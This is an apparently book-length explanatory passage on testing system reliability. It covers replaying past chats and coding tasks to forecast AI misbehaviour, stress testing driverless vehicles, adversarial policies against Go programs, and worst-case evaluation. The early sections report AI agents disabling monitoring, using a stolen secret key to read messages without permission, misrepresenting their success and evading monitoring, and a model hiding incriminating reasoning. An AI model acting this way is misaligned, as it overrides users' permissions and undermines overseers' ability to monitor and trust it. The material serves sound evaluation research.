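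The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setting and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But successive GPT-5 models are similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not show how well the method would work for a model that people use in very different ways.

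Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Still, the variation suggests that testers should replay the most recent conversations, rather than drawing on periods of several weeks or months as the study did.

### Simulating the tools

Copying the product is hardest when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other services. One task can involve hundreds of these steps, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. The tester also can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

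Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the response to each command. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original record, so that a repeated command got the same response and a service that had failed the first time could fail again. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the task, where it could run some commands for real. In addition, it could search a collection of past commands and responses and had read-only access to network services.

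To measure realism, the team showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated version half the time. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a different judge might still detect differences. As a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks to GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

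The company has since used the method on a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. They flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications for a user when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

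The difference is too large to be chance, and any simulation error that affects both models equally cancels out of the comparison. However, OpenAI judged the reasoning as well as the actions, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, since a judge picked the simulated version as real in 42.6% of cases. OpenAI treats the result as one more signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

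### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

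Some errors are much larger than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger in six categories involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools. This makes sense, because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

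Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most, roughly tripling, in judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The ordinary test and the severe one ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, whereas in the three-class example the two kinds of test favoured different systems. Sheahan and Carroll do not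 know whether everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures too. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Better public data for agents is starting to appear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Zhang counted what the agents had already done and did not replay the sessions to a new model. To replay them, a tester would also need the files and services the agents had used.

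### One failure in ten million

Even a perfectly realistic replay will miss very rare failures. Suppose that a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million will contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The tester would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester would need about 30 million conversations, by the same arithmetic as for a run of passes without a failure. In a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times daily.

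The audit also has to detect the failure when it occurs. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's 700,000 real conversations for new misbehaviour, assuming that the audit would reliably detect anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, finding nothing new ruled out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI estimates that its experiments can in practice forecast rates only down to about 1 in 200,000 messages.

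A larger sample would lower these limits, but only for failures that old conversations can trigger. If the new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, no recorded conversation will show how people use it. Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, but this would not help with a tool missing from the records. OpenAI therefore continues to run adversarial tests alongside the simulation, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

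## Searching for failures

Red-teaming is a form of failure search. People can choose the test situations by hand, but a program can run thousands of simulated tests and use each result to choose the next one. Searching this way helps when a system is so reliable that random tests rarely find a failure.

### Choosing the next test

Search programs often score each run by how close the system came to failing, then try conditions similar to those in the runs that came closest. Suppose a simulated truck clears a car by 20 metres in one run and by half a metre in another. Both runs count as passes, but the second is a much better starting point for finding a crash.

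A search's results also depend on its goal. Let $x$ be everything that happens to the system during a run, $P(x)$ the probability of that run in use, $F$ the set of runs that end in failure, and $D(x)$ the damage it causes.

| Goal | What the search looks for | Example with a car cutting in front of a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | Any $x$ in $F$ | Any sensor error that leads to a collision |
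| Worst failure | The $x$ in $F$ with the largest $D(x)$ | The error that leads to the fastest impact |
| Most likely failure | The $x$ in $F$ with the largest $P(x)$ | The most ordinary error that still leads to a collision |

Searching for any failure is easiest, but it can lead to conditions that almost never occur. Searching for the worst failure often leads to even rarer conditions, because the most violent crashes tend to require them. Searching for the most likely failure is meant to avoid such unlikely conditions.

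### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search for the most likely failure. The simulation runs in steps. At each step the search program chooses a disturbance $a$, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of speed, and the system under test responds. If $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states, the problem is to

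$$\text{maximise } P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E.$$

This is how Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state it. The search program solves the problem by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries disturbances, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards choices that earn more. The reward at each step is

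$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed,} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if time has run out without a failure,} \\ \log p(a) - \eta h(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $\log p(a)$ rewards likely disturbances more than unlikely ones. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so over a whole run these terms add up to the log-probability of the full sequence. Koren and colleagues write this term as $-g(a)$, where $g$ must grow as the disturbance becomes less likely. The constant $\alpha$ penalises runs that end without a failure. The function $f(s)$ is usually the distance from failure at the end of the run, for example between a car and a pedestrian, so that a near miss is penalised less than a wide one. The term $\eta h(s)$ can be added to guide the search at each step.

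The weights determine how improbable a failure the search will accept. Let $L_F$ be the summed log-probability of a run that fails and $L_N$ that of a run that doesn't. Leaving out the optional hint, the failing run earns more whenever

$$L_N - L_F < \alpha + \beta f(s).$$

If the right-hand side is 7, the search ranks a failure above the uneventful run only when the failure's disturbances are less than about 1,100 times ($e^7$) more improbable. If it is 10,000, the search ranks practically any failure higher, however improbable its disturbances. A small penalty therefore keeps the search realistic, but the search may find no failures.

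A large penalty can make the failures a search finds less realistic. The program first learns to cause a failure by any means, and real searches stop long before they reach the most likely failure, so the program may never find a more plausible one. A perfect search would still settle on the most likely failure, because no failing run receives the penalty and only the $\log p(a)$ terms rank one failure against another.

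Koren and colleagues want to find the most likely failure because it reveals a weakness that engineers can repair, and because its likelihood is an upper limit on that of every other failure. This limit applies to each failing run separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a billion, but a million other failing runs are nearly as likely, the system fails about once in a thousand runs. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a less likely one. They add that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

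The method has worked on complicated systems such as ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure was defined as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contained too many models of sensors, aircraft and pilots to control individually, so the search instead chose the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generators. The search used an infinite $\alpha$ and no hints, and it found a variety of failures.

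### A commercial truck planner

Most demonstrations of failure search in driving have used simple research planners, which fail often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in the planner of a commercial driverless truck, with support from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the position at which the truck perceives the car. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, and its standard deviation along the road is 2 metres when the car is 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues set these errors at the limit that a sensor specification would allow.

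They compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. The method starts with 500 random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trains the model on them. The model then proposes new sequences, and the cycle repeats. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation below.

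| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Random sampling took 26 hours and found no failures, so it gave engineers nothing to repair. The formula for a run of passes gives 95% confidence that the truck collides in fewer than about 1 in 670 such encounters, if the sensor errors are as assumed.

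AST caused a collision in nearly every run, for about 2 cents of computing each, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. But its sensor errors were far less likely than the diffusion method's. Their natural log-likelihoods differed by 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{599}$. Timing could explain part of this gap, since a later collision adds more steps to the log-likelihood sum, but it could hardly explain all of it. AST's collisions were also more violent, with an average squared impact speed 43% higher.

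AST is designed to find the most likely failure, but the diffusion method found likelier ones, even though it selected runs only by how close the vehicles came. The diffusion method probably stayed realistic because it began with ordinary random errors and moved away from them gradually. AST had settled on a pattern that produced collisions. Warner and colleagues note that a collision needed errors to the left, yet AST first pushed the errors to the right for no useful purpose. They also warn that AST's collisions tend to be variations of a single failure, so the 94.6% of its 300 runs that ended in collision represent something much closer to a handful of distinct failures than to 284.

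The diffusion method finds more likely errors, but these do not show that collisions are common either. Any particular sequence of random errors is extremely improbable, even one that occurs in ordinary driving. The collision rate depends on how many of the plausible sequences end in a collision, and none of the 2,000 randomly sampled sequences did. To estimate the rate from the failures found, the tester needs rare-event simulation.

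Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues varied AST's settings one at a time, with 300 training runs for each. These are the results for the penalty $\alpha$, with the other settings at their defaults.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

Broadly, a larger penalty led to more collisions but less likely errors, as the inequality above suggests. However, a penalty of 1,000 produced more collisions than 500 did, and with more likely errors. Some of these differences may be luck, because training was so short. The learning rate, which controls how strongly the program changes after each batch of results, had an even larger effect. At both the highest and the lowest rate tried, collisions fell to 3% of runs and the errors became much more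 likely, with average log-probabilities of −1,186 and −1,885. At these rates, AST's results were similar to those of the diffusion method.

Some changes improved realism without lowering the collision rate. Letting the program remember ten times as many past runs raised the log-probability from −5,360 to −3,182, while the collision rate rose from 96% to 98%. So part of the apparent trade-off between finding failures and keeping them probable comes from poor tuning. A tester who reports only the collision rate would have no reason to look for such improvements.

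Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion method's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 metres per second squared. The other five were failures of the planner. On average, however, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck that reacts too late will also reach that point, so some of the four may have been avoidable earlier. Warner and colleagues give no such breakdown for AST's collisions.

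### Keeping severe scenarios meaningful

A known weakness of AST was that it found failures the tested system could not have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing and found that the car was not to blame for the most common failure. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by.

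Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had driven improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. They defined improper driving as breaking the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which specify safe distances and how a driver must respond once a gap becomes unsafe. In most of the collisions the search then found, the car had broken these rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led it to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. To keep the search from repeating itself, they also tried a bonus for collisions unlike those already found. This bonus conflicts with the aim of finding the most likely failure, since an unusual collision can now receive a higher reward than a likely one.

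Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a benchmark driver instead. Their program, CARS, picks the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest threat and steers it towards the car under test. After a collision, the tester replays the scene. The attacking vehicle follows the same path, but a model of a careful and competent driver now controls the speed of the car under test. The collision counts against the system only if the careful driver would have avoided it. The main driver model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

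By this standard, 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced on a set of city scenes were preventable, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other programs. The result depends somewhat on the benchmark, since two alternative driver models gave 79.7% and 97.1%. In 73.8% of cases, all three models avoided the collision. The attacking vehicle in CARS also exceeded physical limits in only 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% to 73% for the other programs.

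The reward that trains CARS covers approaching and hitting the car, but not whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision. The collisions seem to be preventable when the attacker's sustained approach leaves time to react. This worked less well at German roundabouts, where only 57.5% of collisions were preventable. Xiao and colleagues point out that the simulated careful driver can only brake, so collisions avoidable by steering are counted as unavoidable. The test may also overcount preventable collisions, because the attacking vehicle does not adjust when the careful driver slows down, whereas one trying to cause a crash would.

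A preventable collision may still be unlike anything that happens on the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, a program meant to generate scenarios that resemble real crashes. CrashSim starts with a recorded traffic scene, in which a model that interprets images and text identifies a vehicle that might plausibly cause trouble. The program then finds a similar crash in a small library of real ones and uses that crash's movements and timing to guide a diffusion model that generates the traffic.

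Real drivers usually try to avoid a crash, while the attackers in many simulations accelerate until impact. Emergency reactions such as hard braking made up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when Peng and colleagues removed the library. CrashSim's mix of crash types was also fairly close to reality. Moving 9.3% of the scenarios to a different one of five broad categories would have made it match, compared with 28.1% without the model that interprets the scene. Peng and colleagues had given that model real crash statistics, so the close match is partly built in.

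They then tested five driving programs. On a normalised scale, the average performance of the best and worst programs differed by 0.08 on ordinary recorded scenes and by 0.58 on CrashSim's scenes, so the severe test separates the programs much better. It is less certain whether this test ranks them correctly for real use, for the same reason that the rival in the three-class example looked better on severe tests. CrashSim's mix of scenarios follows crashes between human drivers, and a driverless car may crash in other circumstances.

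### Opponents for Go programs

A search can find serious weaknesses even in a system that performs extremely well on average. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could also feed any position into KataGo's network to see how it would reply.

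The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo improves its play by exploring possible continuations before each move, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo explored ten million of them. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

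When KataGo played without looking ahead, Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked it into passing too early and so ending the game while behind. They found the ring attack after adding a rule that prevented early passing and running the search again.

Adversaries also beat later defences. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that adversary further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. Another adversary won 91% of games at a moderate setting with a different strategy that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

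Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender explored 512 continuations per move. A Go program with a different type of neural network also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains mainly against copies of itself, since copies seldom exploit a blind spot they share.

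The defences did make the programs harder to beat. According to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*, the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender explored 4,096 continuations per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that attacks on the defended programs took more computing power to find. That holds mainly when the defender explores many continuations. At 256 per move, the new adversary was winning over 60% of games after less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program. The adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games even at 65,536 continuations. Withstanding every known attack is therefore a much weaker test of a system than withstanding a new search directed at it.

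### Which repairs make a system safer

Testers may assume that a system becomes safer in step with the number of failures they find and repair. Frankl and colleagues give a model for checking this. Suppose that a program has several faults, where a fault means a group of failing inputs that one repair removes. Fault $i$ causes a failure in use with probability $q_i$ per input, and each test detects it with probability $d_i$. After $T$ tests, with a repair for every fault detected, the expected failure probability in use is

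$$\sum_i q_i (1-d_i)^T.$$

Here $(1-d_i)^T$ is the chance that every test misses fault $i$, in which case the fault still contributes $q_i$. Repairing the fault gains at most $q_i$, however dramatic the failure was or however often the search produced it. In naturalistic testing $d_i = q_i$, so testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. If there is only one fault, failure search is better than the same number of naturalistic tests whenever $d$ exceeds $q$. If the budget allows either $T_D$ search tests or $T_R$ naturalistic ones, search is better when $d\,T_D$ exceeds $q\,T_R$, provided $d$ and $q$ are both small.

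The three-class example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose each class has a single fault, which causes all the failures in that class. The system initially fails 30.9 times per million situations in use. After 20 tests of extreme situations, with the fault repaired at the first failure, the expected failure rate is 11.1 per million. A naturalistic tester would need about 68,000 tests to reach the same expected rate.

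But a tester who stays with extreme situations cannot get below 10.9 per million, because the remaining failures occur elsewhere. The naturalistic tester would do better after about 70,000 tests. If the searching tester then runs 5,000 tests in hard situations, the expected rate falls to about 1.3 per million. Searching is therefore useful as long as it targets situations where repairs still reduce the rate.

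Searching for failures can also go badly wrong if testers keep finding and repairing faults that hardly ever cause a failure in use, which Frankl and colleagues call a "debugger's nightmare". In one example, a program has one large fault, with a failure probability of 1 in 100, and five small ones of 1 in 1,000 each. The total failure probability is 0.015, and the target is 0.01 or less. The testers can run six tests.

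| Result after six tests | Naturalistic testing | Failure search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Expected failure probability after repairs | 0.0144 | 0.0124 |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The search runs one test for each fault, with a 50% chance of detecting each small fault but only a 1% chance of detecting the large one. It finds faults 11 times as often as naturalistic testing and reduces the expected failure probability slightly more. But it is less likely to reach the target, because that requires repairing either the large fault or all five small ones. The number of faults found would therefore be a very misleading measure of progress.

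Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another example, a program has one fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 19 faults with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Failure search is good at finding the large fault but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with failure search and 0.00250 with naturalistic testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 tests naturalistic testing is much better, at 0.0007 compared with 0.0019. For a system that already fails very rarely, however, naturalistic tests will almost never find anything to repair. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only failure search then has some hope of improving the system further, though it may still find nothing that matters.

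In the model, every repair removes its fault completely and causes no new ones. This assumption is optimistic for ordinary software and more so for learned systems, which are usually repaired by more training. Retraining KataGo stopped one version of the ring attack but left others that look almost the same to a person. In the model's terms, the repair removed part of $q_i$, and the search had to start again on the remainder.

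The model also treats each $q_i$ as fixed, which is reasonable when failures depend on weather or sensor noise, but less so when someone can benefit from causing them. Ring-shaped groups were so rare in KataGo's games against itself that a repair would have seemed worthless under the formula. After the attack became known, online players looked for other versions of it, and the developer also added those positions to the training games. When opponents can choose the situation, a tester should judge a fault by how easily they could find and use it, as well as by how often it has occurred.

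## Worst cases within a plausible range

An evaluator usually has some idea of the operating distribution $P$ but cannot be sure of it. Next winter may bring more ice than the recordings contain, and people may start asking a language model for different things. A plain average under $P$ makes no allowance for such changes, while an unrestricted search for failures ignores how often anything happens. The middle course is to report the highest failure probability over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible distributions:

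$$p_{\mathcal{U}} = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)].$$

Here $\sup$ means the maximum or, if there is no maximum, the value that the average can approach but not reach. If the set contains only $P$, the result is the ordinary failure probability, about 0.003% in the three-class example. If the set contains every distribution, the result is 20%, because one of those distributions consists entirely of extreme situations.

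The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field back to a 1958 study of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Researchers in the field look for the decision with the least bad worst case. An evaluator already has a finished system and only needs to calculate its worst case.

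### Three kinds of uncertainty set

One kind of set lets each input change slightly. If $\delta$ is the change and $\gamma$ its largest permitted size, the worst case is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} f(x+\delta)\right].$$

For a photograph, $\gamma$ might limit how much the brightness of any pixel can change. Each photograph appears as often as before but changes, within that limit, in whatever way does the most harm. This suits sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but it does not cover a change in the mix of scenes, such as more driving at night.

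Another kind limits how far the whole distribution can move. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each situation has become and averages it over the new distribution. In the three-class example, a limit of 0.036 lets extreme situations rise from 0.01% of use to about 1%, and the failure probability to about 0.2%. A limit of 0.6 lets them rise to about 10%, and the failure probability to 2%. Few people could say beforehand which limit is more reasonable. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, complain that sets like this follow mathematical convenience and are often difficult to interpret.

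The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand. It is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \pi}[d(x,x')].$$

Each $\pi$ is a plan for moving probability from situations $x$ under $P$ to situations $x'$ under $Q$, and $d$ is the distance between two situations. The evaluator has to define $d$, which includes deciding how far a dry road is from an icy one.

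A density-ratio cap is easier to explain. It requires that no situation become more than $\Gamma$ times as likely as it is under $P$:

$$Q(x) \le \Gamma\, P(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

### Working out the cap

To find the worst distribution under a cap of $\Gamma$, the evaluator ranks situations from most to least dangerous, then multiplies each one's probability by $\Gamma$, starting at the top, until the total reaches 100%. The remaining situations get zero probability. The failure rate under this distribution is the average over the worst $1/\Gamma$ of situations, which finance specialists call the conditional value at risk.

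With $\Gamma = 100$ in the three-class example, extreme situations go from 0.01% of use to 1% and hard ones from 0.99% to 99%, which leaves no room for ordinary ones. The worst case is

$$0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00299,$$

or about 0.3%. The table also gives the results for the rival system, which handles extreme situations better and hard ones worse.

| Cap $\Gamma$ | Share of use that counts | Worst case, original system | Worst case, rival |
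|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.003% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.45% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 20% | 10% |

The original system fails less often in real use, but it looks better than the rival only when the cap is below about 385. A buyer who chose $\Gamma = 1{,}000$ to be safe would buy the rival, and would be right only if extreme situations could really become hundreds of times more common.

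These figures assume that all situations within a class have the same chance of failure, which is 1 in 5 for extreme situations. If the system instead always failed in a fifth of extreme situations and never in the rest, the results for caps up to 10,000 would barely change, but the result for a cap of 50,000 would rise from 20% to 100%.

There is a shortcut that avoids ranking the situations. For any threshold $\eta$ and any $Q$ within the cap,

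$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[(f-\eta)_+] \;\le\; \eta + \Gamma\, \mathbb{E}_P[(f-\eta)_+],$$

where $(f-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which $f$ exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The first step holds because dropping negative terms can only raise an average, and the second because no situation is more than $\Gamma$ times likelier under $Q$. The right-hand side involves only $P$, and its smallest value over all $\eta$ is exactly the worst case. The evaluator therefore searches for one number instead of searching through distributions.

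### Estimating the worst case from test results

In practice nobody observes $f(x)$. Each test ends in a pass or a failure, and an evaluator who treats those outcomes as failure probabilities of 0 and 1 will get $\Gamma$ times the overall failure rate, up to 100%. For $\Gamma = 10{,}000$ in the three-class example, that would be 31% instead of 20%. Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing some attributes, such as a patient's age and race, and fitting a model that uses them to predict the average loss (a measure of error, of which failure is the simplest kind). They then average over the share of a separate part of the data with the highest predicted loss, and correct for errors in the fitted model. Using more attributes generally makes the result more pessimistic, because the worst share can then be made up of narrower groups.

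The method was applied to four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. A simple linear model performed about as well as the other three, even in the worst 5% of patients. But all four had much higher losses in that group than on average, up to six times as high.

A second experiment is a closer test of whether such figures predict anything. Li and colleagues compared four models that identify land use in satellite images. On images taken before 2014, all four had an accuracy of about 60%, and a model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A different model had the best worst-case figures. It was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time and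 the others 31% to 33%. Ranking the models by worst case had therefore identified the better model without using any later images. However, the trial was not blind, because earlier research had already reported good results for this kind of CLIP model on the same dataset.

A large cap also needs a lot of data. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) point out that the standard error of the estimate grows in proportion to the cap. They add that the fitted model may smooth over a rare region with many failures, which makes the worst case look better than it is. A random sample of 10,000 situations would be too small to estimate the 20% in the three-class example, since only about one of them would be extreme.

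### Letting only some things change

A cap on whole situations lets everything change at once, including things the evaluator has good reason to think will stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency patients. They wanted to know what would happen at a hospital where doctors order a certain laboratory test more or less often. When they let all patient characteristics vary, the worst case had a very different mix of ages, a change they were not trying to study. They therefore fixed the distribution of demographics and disease and let only the ordering of tests change.

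They checked the result at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data (a cap of about 2.6), chosen in this way, also had a 23% rate. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate and well within its 95% confidence interval.

This is encouraging, but it is one comparison within one hospital network, and the evaluators already knew the second hospital's ordering rate when they chose the 39%. Li and colleagues argue that the formula does not correct for estimation error as its designers claim. If they are right, the confidence interval may be unreliable.

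### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers long measured the effect of small input changes by the failure rate under either random noise of a known kind or the most harmful change. In 2021 Leslie Rice and colleagues proposed a continuum of measures between the two, and in 2022 *Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposed tolerating failure under a small fraction of changes.

Such a tolerance works very differently from a cap. In the three-class example, a tolerance of 0.01% excludes the extreme class, while a cap of 10,000 averages over that class alone and gives 20%.

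The tolerance also assumes that the evaluator knows how the noise is distributed. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and searches a set of noise distributions for the one that causes the most errors, while keeping every change within a fixed size. The table gives the results for a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each figure is the share of originally correct classifications that the classifier still gets right.

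| Largest change to a pixel value (scale of 0 to 255) | Uniform random noise | Worst noise distribution found | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

With changes of up to 16, the same classifier on the same photographs is almost perfect or almost useless, depending on how the changes arise. Wang and colleagues prove that the middle figure always lies between the other two, and that it falls to the worst case if the set includes every distribution, because one of them puts all its probability on the most harmful change. The middle figure therefore depends on how they restricted the set. It was 76.3% when they allowed mixtures of seven bell curves and 73.1% with twelve.

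The search also missed the worst distribution. The classifier got 76.3% right when the noise could depend on both the photograph and its label, but only 64.9% when it could depend on the label alone. The more flexible noise includes the less flexible kind, so its true worst case must be 64.9% or lower. An incomplete search makes the system look safer than it is, so Wang and colleagues' figures are not guaranteed lower limits on accuracy, even within the set they chose.

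### Choosing the size of the set

The best evidence for how large a set should be is how much conditions have changed before. In the warfarin study, Li and colleagues wanted good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest such group made up 5% of the data, which gives a cap of 20 on how many times larger a group's share can become. Similarly, Austin accounts for about 6% of the miles in the four cities in the Waymo crash figures, so a cap of 16 is just enough to cover a fleet that drives only in Austin. The worst case is then Austin's rate of 10.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.6 overall.

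Past changes can also indicate how much to allow for things that nobody recorded. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies in which researchers at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments, and tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another. Prediction ranges that assumed no difference between sites missed the true result too often, and adjusting for recorded traits such as age and education did not fix this. Worst-case ranges reliably contained the result but were too wide to be much use, even though Jin and colleagues set their width using data that an evaluator would not normally have.

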